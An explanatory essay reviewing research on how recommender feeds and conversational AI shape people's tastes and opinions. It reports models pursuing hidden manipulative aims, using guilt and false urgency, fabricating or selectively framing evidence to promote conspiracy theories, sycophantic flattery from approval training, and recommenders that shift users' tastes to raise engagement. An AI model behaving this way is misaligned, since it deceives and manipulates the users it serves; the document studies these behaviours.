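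Giving people what they say they want can reduce their exposure to opposing views. Milli and colleagues built each person a new timeline from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. Such a timeline does well by Frankfurt's test but could do badly by the test of responsiveness to evidence. However, the pool of tweets was small, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them.

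### What a feed can teach people about themselves

Brown also thinks feeds can make people more authentic. To live by her deepest desires, someone has to know what they are, and other people often help her find out, as a colleague's question about her career helped the lawyer who really wanted to paint. Brown believes a feed can do the same. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and seldom thinks about his attraction to men. Hao notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people. This makes him think about his bisexuality, and he comes to want to explore it. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House. Before she realised that she was bisexual, Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic".

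The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about one's own mind from recommendations. An algorithm bases them on what similar people have done, and he thinks that someone who simply accepts the result gives up making up her own mind. Brown replies that Hao and House didn't simply accept the result, because the recommendations prompted a question that they answered themselves. This seems right, but the question may rest on a mistake about why the recommendations appeared.

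Brown's case of Farah shows how a recommender system can mislead someone about herself. Farah is a Muslim woman from a conservative family who has made progressive Muslim friends while living abroad and now considers herself progressive. She notices that her feed contains many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative. This annoys her, so she makes a greater effort to surround herself with progressive friends and sees less of her conservative relatives. But the main reason for the posts may be that she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, in which case she is trying to overcome a conservative side she never had.

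Farah's life may still go better with more progressive friends, as Brown allows. But her new resolve looks doubtful by Colburn's test, because she might abandon it if she learned about the address. Her case also differs from Ana's in that the conservative posts didn't persuade her, and she moved away from what they recommended. She changed because of what she thought the posts revealed about her, and a platform that studied only whether its content persuaded people would miss this change.

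Mistakes like Farah's are probably common. Researchers find that users develop their own, often inaccurate, theories of how their feeds choose posts. Even the engineers may be unable to explain those choices simply. In 2018, black Netflix users reported that the service seemed to be choosing films for them by race. Brown describes this as an unintended effect of a system that uses whatever patterns predict engagement. He thinks feeds should explain their recommendations, but a notice that "users like you" had watched a post would not have helped Farah, because she still wouldn't have known whether she resembled those users in her behaviour or only in where she lived.

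### Induced preference shift

The scoring example treated Ana's tastes as fixed, but what people watch can change what they want to watch next. An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants that is caused by the system's own choices. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe it with a model that repeats the same sequence at every step:

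1. The user is in some internal state, z, which includes her current preferences, u.
2. The system shows her a list of items, s, and she chooses one of them, x.
3. The system earns a reward equal to her engagement with x. In the model this is the product of u and x, which is higher the better the item matches her preferences.
4. She moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on her old state and on the list: P(next z | z, s).

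The fourth step causes the problem because the next state depends on the list. A system that selects what to show Ana tonight therefore also partly determines what she will be like tomorrow.

Suppose a recommender system can show a user item A or item B. Item A yields a reward of 0.6 and leaves her tastes unchanged, so the next item also yields 0.6. Item B yields only 0.5, but it changes her tastes so that the next item yields 0.9. A system that maximises the reward from a single step picks A, but one that maximises the total over two steps picks B, because 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 is more than 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. B still wins, by 0.95 to 0.90, if the system gives the second step half the weight of the first. A wins only if the second step has less than a third of the weight of the first.

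The calculation would be the same whether item B gave the user a love of birdsong or a fear of her neighbours, because the reward counts engagement regardless of whether it comes from the tastes she started with. The system doesn't need any concept of taste. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error towards whatever earns more reward over time, so it could lead the system to recommend B merely because high engagement tends to follow.

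Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started all users near the same point. They made users' choices more predictable in two other regions, so a system could get more engagement from users who moved there. Over 1,000 simulated runs, a recommender trained for the long term had an average engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that optimized only one step ahead. The long-term recommender moved users far from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region. The researchers then scored the same choices by users' original tastes. The one-step recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08, which means that the long-term recommender's users ended up choosing items they would at first have given almost no value.

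The short-sighted system also changed people's tastes, though much less. A system can therefore shift tastes without planning ahead, but planning ahead gives it an incentive to do so.

Deciding whether a recommender induced a shift also requires estimating what would have happened without it. Ana might have tired of the payroll office without watching any clips. Carroll and colleagues approximate the "natural" course of a person's tastes by simulating how they would develop if the recommender chose items at random. This removes the system's influence, but a random feed still favours whatever the platform has most of.

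The simulation shows less about real people. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which shifting users' tastes would benefit the system. They based their model of how tastes change on an economic theory in which people move towards preferences that are convenient to have. They acknowledge that real users are more complicated and that the results might not carry over to them.

Carroll and colleagues describe training for long-term engagement as a growing trend on real platforms. They cite work by YouTube and Meta, among others, that used reinforcement learning in recommenders and brought significant gains in practice. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative or otherwise undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. This is evidence that companies have trained recommenders for long-term engagement, but not that any of those systems learned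 to change people's tastes for profit.

The distinction between algorithms that plan and those that don't is also less clear than the example suggests. Platforms test versions of their ranking algorithms on groups of users and favour the versions that retain more people. If a test ran long enough for users' tastes to change, the platform could select a version that changes them profitably, even if that version optimises only one step ahead. The company's testing would then have the same effect as long-term planning by the algorithm. This is a conjecture, but it suggests that regulators and auditors should ask how a company selects its algorithms as well as how they work.

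Users can also resist a recommender's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, analyse a mathematical model in which a person's opinion after each click is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and the recommended item. If she doesn't click, the item drops out of the average. A "reactive" user clicks less often each time her opinion strays too far from where it began. They prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her original view, her clicking eventually dwindles to nothing. The recommender then no longer influences her directly, though it may still do so through friends who go on clicking. The model has not been fitted to human data. It assumes that her original opinion keeps pulling her back, and that she remembers what she used to think and notices that she has moved,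 which is difficult when the change takes months.

### Effects on what people see

Experiments on real feeds can supply the comparison that Ana's story lacks by randomly assigning different feeds to similar people. What these experiments measure matters, because a feed can change what people see without changing how they feel, or briefly change how they feel without changing what they think.

The evidence is strongest for exposure. Twitter and academic collaborators ran one of the largest studies, a randomized experiment with about 2 million users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a later study of account visibility on Twitter, reports that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones but did not appear to amplify extreme political groups.

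Milli and colleagues' participants also described the tone of the tweets. Tweets from the engagement ranking were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those from the chronological timeline, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The researchers got broadly the same results when they had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets. Each person's two timelines reflected the same choice of accounts to follow, so that choice can't fully explain the differences. But the ranking may have influenced whom people followed over the years, which would also affect the chronological timeline.

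The most detailed study of X (Twitter until July 2023) is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study, and some installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

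Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and those from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. Conservative posts rose from about 15% to 17%, and liberal posts from 32% to 33%. The algorithm therefore favoured conservative posts in relative terms, although participants saw more liberal posts than conservative ones in both feeds.

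Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links from other websites. This counts against the once common belief that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers step by step into political extremism. Gauthier and colleagues add that research on Google's search engine and on YouTube has found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already agree with.

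### Effects on how people feel

Milli and colleagues asked participants how each tweet made them feel. Tweets from the engagement ranking made them angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly sadder and more anxious. The tweets also made them slightly happier. The researchers had predicted the increase in happiness but had expected the negative feelings to decrease. The ranking seems to have selected tweets that provoked stronger feelings of every kind.

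The same tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and a little better about their own side. Participants reported these reactions in a survey immediately after reading each tweet, so the effects may have faded within the hour. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

Researchers who looked for lasting effects have often found none. Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks on either feed made no detectable difference to a combined measure of party allegiance and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The estimate was close to zero and precise enough to rule out a large effect. They also found no significant effect on participants' wellbeing.

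A more targeted experiment did change how people felt about the opposing party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) developed a way to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded, without the platform's cooperation, and tested it on 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. They moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility between the parties down the feed for some participants and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the opposing party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare the effect to about three years of ordinary change in polarisation, but they could not say how long it would last.

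These results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure to one kind of post, which they had reason to think was harmful. Switching X's algorithm on or off changes many things at once, and the algorithm adds comedy and sport as well as hostility. How a feed ranks hostile posts can evidently affect how people feel about their opponents, but it doesn't follow that every engagement-based feed makes people more polarised overall.

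### Effects on what people think

For several years the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no effect on political opinions. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The studies, published in 2023, found that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the apps, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. A related study found that reshared posts increased the amount of political news in people's feeds without detectably affecting their beliefs. Critics worried that experiments run with a platform's cooperation might not be fully independent, though this alone is no reason to dismiss the results.

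Gauthier and colleagues noticed that these experiments had switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. On X, they could also study the effect of switching it on, because 24% of their participants had been using the chronological feed. The table gives the main effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk marking those that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

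| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Party allegiance and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

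About 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The results appear to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching the algorithm off did not change any of these opinions. A small sample can't explain this, because the group that started on the algorithm was about three times as large as the group that started on the chronological feed.

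The researchers' main explanation is that people start following accounts that the algorithm shows them. Participants who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and a chronological feed would keep showing them those accounts. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off would miss this influence, which may be why the Meta studies found no effect. This influence would also explain why people's opinions can change when they leave a platform. One experiment found that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, although a similar study in 2020 found an effect on voting that did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

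This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and more inclined to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got the same results, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect how people react to an algorithmic feed. The findings also come from one platform in one summer, and Meta's users may never have changed their opinions. Neither the null results on Facebook and Instagram nor the results from X therefore show whether Meta's feeds had any influence.

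The seven-week experiment changed people's opinions about current events but not their party allegiance. The University of St.Gallen's summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. Ana's attachment to security is probably more like an identity than an opinion about a news story. No experiment described here measured a value like that, so the case that a feed could change it rests on the formal model and on stories like those of Hao and House.

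Even where opinions did change, the experiments don't show whether the new opinions are people's own. The participants on X chose which accounts to follow, and some may have found arguments there that they would accept however long they reflected. Others may have absorbed a view because they kept seeing it. Researchers could begin to tell these groups apart by explaining to participants, after the final survey, what the algorithm had promoted and how opinions had shifted as a result, and then asking the same questions again. Someone who kept her view and could still explain why she held it would have a good claim to call it her own by Colburn's test.

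## How conversational AI persuades

Unlike a feed, an assistant can answer Ana's objections as she raises them. It can produce a dozen relevant figures in seconds and fit its case to what she has told it about her savings and her father. It can also pursue an aim she doesn't know about, because the company that deploys it can give it instructions that users never see.

Researchers have studied all of these features by randomly assigning people to different conversations. Most of the experiments measure how much people's opinions change, which doesn't show whether the influence was rational persuasion or manipulation. Some also record how the assistant changed those opinions, and in one series researchers went back to participants and corrected what the assistant had told them.

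### Conversation, facts and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

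Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model instead of talking with one. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 2.9 percentage points (41%) with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with its GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. A nine-minute conversation contains more material than a 200-word message, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from answering people's objections.

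The researchers randomly gave the models one of several strategies. Some came from research on human persuasion, such as moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask about a person's experience and listen before they argue. The best strategy was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less persuasive than that basic instruction. Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

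Personal details added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of using them added more than one point. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and her explanation of it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age and party. The result counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting profiles of them. But every model could read what the participant typed, so the experiment measured the benefit of having a profile in advance, not of adapting to someone's replies. An assistant that had heard about Ana's bad days for three months would also know far more about her than these models knew about the participants.

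Larger models persuaded more, but later training often mattered more than size. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in pre-training would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, which they treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pre-training.

The researchers also built a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. The method is a clear case of what Klenk calls careless influence, because it selects replies only by how persuasive they are predicted to be.

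### Persuasiveness and accuracy

If facts persuade, it matters whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. However, the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

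They also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with these settings contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained five or six, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

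The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a developer that stopped its assistant from making false claims would protect users from false beliefs, but the assistant might remain nearly as persuasive.

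### Comparison with expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

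The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the policies they would argue for, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each human group moved opinions compared with the control group and how much further the AI models moved them.

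| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but their improvement was not statistically significant. (The lead in that row comes from a comparison within the second experiment. Calculated in the same way, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

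The AI lost its advantage when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, doing no better than the coached debaters. Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

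Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The difference matters for authenticity. If Ana hears forty facts and one answers the worry holding her back, the assistant has helped her find a reason of her own. If she gives in because there were forty, she has made a mistake, since anyone can produce a long list of facts to support a bad conclusion.

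People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked to the feeling of having learned a lot as closely as accurate ones were.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI model or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. People gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking with the AI and 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. However, the canvassers had to type and might have done better in person.

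Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked with the AI about Save the Children did not give significantly more when they received another £1. A single conversation of about 15 minutes is therefore unlikely to remake anyone's values. Ana talked with her assistant for three months, and these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations add up or only renew an effect that would otherwise fade.

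### Manipulative methods and hidden aims

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure how often a model uses manipulative methods separately from how much it changes people. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal, such as getting them to put more money in the riskier of two funds. For half of these participants, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative methods, and for the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

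Another language model then searched the replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model that wrote them was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. A model with a goal may therefore use such methods without being told to.

Using more than three times as many cues often made no difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people reversed their opinion or staked part of a cash bonus on their choice. In health, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than either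 the cards or the other version, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

Results for individual cues were also mixed. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of opinion, while maligning other people and casting doubt on the person's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

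Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which a manipulative attempt does by working against someone's ability to reason, from outcome harm, which depends on what that person ends up believing or doing. Klenk similarly distinguishes manipulative action from manipulated behaviour. If an assistant tries to make Ana feel guilty about staying in her job and she is unmoved, a test of outcomes would show no harm, although most people would say she had grounds for complaint.

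Every model in the Google study had a secret goal, so the study can't isolate the effect of secrecy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) included assistants with no hidden aim. It tested a framework called PUPPET with 1,035 participants in the US and the UK. Each participant picked an everyday question on a topic such as money, work or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, such as making users emotionally reliant on the assistant or steering them towards sponsored products. Others had a prosocial hidden aim, such as encouraging users to seek support from people they knew or to consider cheaper options.

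When the assistant had a hidden aim, users' beliefs moved towards it by an average of 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points when it had no hidden aim. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, which is small relative to the variation between people. Harmful aims moved beliefs by about 10 points, while prosocial aims had almost no effect. Giving the assistant a profile of the user's background, values and personality made no significant difference, which agrees with the British results on personal details.

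Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. But they suggest that the prosocial assistants had less effect because most people probably already agreed that they should rest or protect their privacy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a bad aim makes an assistant more convincing. It also doesn't separate the effect of hiding an aim from the effect of having one, because the assistants without a hidden aim weren't arguing for anything. Separating the two would require another group whose assistant openly declared the same aim.

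Two other findings fit the Google results. Shen and colleagues tested existing methods of detecting manipulation in text, and none predicted well how far people's beliefs had moved. They also note that in Sabour and colleagues' experiment on financial and emotional decisions, an assistant with a covert aim did nearly as well without explicit psychological tactics as with them. An auditor who looked only for guilt trips and false deadlines would miss much of the influence of an assistant that chose reasonable-sounding advice to serve someone else's purpose.

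### Writing assistants

An assistant can also change opinions without arguing with anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. The suggestions affected the opinions they expressed both in the post and in a survey afterwards.

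A more recent study by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while the software suggested ways to complete their sentences that always favoured one side. Compared with a control group, their attitudes shifted towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. That is more than a tenth of the scale's range, so the effect looks similar in size to that of a persuasive conversation, although the topics and measures differ.

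Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own attitudes had changed, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the change. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than static text did. Scientific American reports that even people who used none of the suggested words moved towards the position the suggestions favoured.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, offers a possible explanation. Writers normally search their memory for something to say, but with the assistant they shifted to judging and developing its ideas. Even a writer who rejects a suggestion has spent that moment thinking about the assistant's idea instead of recalling her own.

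This kind of influence does worse on Colburn's test than an open argument does. If Ana used such software to write to her sister about her job, she might come away a little more dissatisfied and explain this by the reasons in her letter. An observer would mention the suggestions, including some that she had deleted. If she learned of their influence and decided that her reasons were good anyway, the view might still be hers. But when an assistant argues with her, she at least knows that she is hearing a case and can ask who is making it and why, whereas a suggested ending to her own sentence gives her little reason to ask.

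### Reducing and raising belief in conspiracy theories

The ability to answer a person's particular reasons for a belief can also do good. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which talking with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues studied theories about events that were still developing.

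An assistant that can talk people out of a false belief might also be able to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

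Every participant had a persuasive conversation, so there was no control group, but earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change among people who talked with an AI about something unrelated. Participants also rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against conspiracies. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because the promoting model agreed with something people already half believed.

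Arguing for the truth was more effective in some respects. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted social media posts about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share them. Arguing against the theories changed what people were willing to share much more than arguing for them did, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

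In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when raising belief fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when lowering belief hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the model was leading people towards false conclusions with mostly true claims. This is usually called paltering, and it can involve stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two true statements side by side so that they imply something untrue.

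Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers asked them to and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories whatever its instructions were, and belief fell by 14 points when it was told to promote them. A company can evidently build a capable assistant that resists such instructions.

### Whether argument from facts can wrong the listener

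The philosophers Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion can be wrongful when it takes place online. This is surprising, because giving someone reasons is the standard example of treating her as a person who can think for herself. The experiments suggest several ways an assistant's rational persuasion could be wrongful.

An assistant can mislead Ana by selecting which true facts to give her, even if she checks every one. It can also make claims faster than anyone can check them. The AI models in the contest with the debaters made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take more than an hour. A company can also choose each reply for how likely it is to change someone's mind, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their reward model. Each reply might contain a respectable argument, but the system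 would have compared a dozen possible answers to Ana's last objection and sent the one most likely to overcome it.

One reply is that she can still judge the reasons. She can ask for the case against resigning, consult a friend or wait a month. If she thinks it over and finds the argument good, it seems condescending to tell her that someone wronged her by making it. Human experts know more than the people they advise, yet few people think a doctor wrongs a patient by fluently explaining the evidence on smoking. A rule against effective argument would also have prevented the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

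This reply shows that being persuaded by a skilful speaker is not a wrong in itself. The AI that wrote at human speed persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters, and few would say that the debaters had violated anyone's autonomy merely by arguing well. But the reply assumes that listeners have the information they need to judge what they are told. People in those experiments could hardly tell a partner who made many false claims from one who made few. They would find it even harder to notice what a partner had left out, since they could examine only what was said. A doctor's professional duties and the chance of a second opinion also give patients some protection, while Ana may not know whose interests her assistant serves.

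Akbulut and colleagues include some of these conditions in their definition of rational persuasion, which requires transparent goals, trustworthy evidence and room for reflection. Much of the fact-filled persuasion in the experiments would not meet that definition, so Mitchell and Douglas's claim would apply to fewer cases. The broader definition requires only offering reasons for someone to assess. Under it, an assistant that misleads people with true statements is still persuading rationally, and some rational persuasion is clearly wrongful. Under either definition, knowing that an assistant persuades by giving information isn't enough to tell whether it treats people properly.

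The experiments differ in how well they can distinguish good reasons from manipulation. The donation study and the studies of writing assistants measured changes in behaviour or attitudes, which look the same whether someone found a good reason or was tricked. Both of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies also checked whether the claims were accurate, so they can detect persuasion by false information but not by selective use of true information. The Google study counted manipulative methods, and Shen and colleagues compared assistants with and without hidden aims. Both can show that the process was suspect, but neither tested whether people would keep their new opinions once they knew how they had been influenced.

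Costello and colleagues came closer to Colburn's test, which asks whether people can keep a belief after learning how they came by it. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, they told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth, the researchers also corrected the model that had argued against the theories, and its effect on belief survived. The second conversation contained new arguments as well as a disclosure, so those arguments may explain some of the results. It also dealt only with false claims, so it would have had little to correct if the assistant had misled people by paltering.

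## How training on user approval rewards flattery and deference

Ana's assistant praised her because its training had rewarded answers that people liked. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the assistant what to argue for, but nobody gave Ana's assistant an opinion about her job, and its developer had nothing to gain from her resignation.

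### How a preference for agreement becomes a habit

Developers train an assistant to produce answers that score well with a reward model, also called a preference model. The reward model learns from people's ratings, which may be choices between two answers to the same message or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If people even slightly prefer agreement to correction, agreement earns a higher score.

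The standard preference model gives each answer a score, r, and predicts how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Training on approval can turn raters' slight preference for praise into an assistant that praises almost every time. Suppose raters compare two answers to one of Ana's messages that are equally accurate and useful, and they choose the one that praises her 55% of the time. The preference model can match this by scoring the answer with praise 0.20 higher. Developers usually train the assistant to maximize the score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving too far from the model they started with. The best trade-off multiplies the starting model's odds of praise by e^(0.20/β). If that model praised Ana half the time, the assistant would praise her 88% of the time with β at 0.1, and 98% with β at 0.05.

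Real answers differ in many ways at once, and raters who care about accuracy can steer training away from flattery and deference. But someone who rates an answer right away can't know how Ana's resignation will turn out, so ratings mostly reflect what pleases people immediately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to an earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy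 in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that memory does so in general.

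Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user test measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users.

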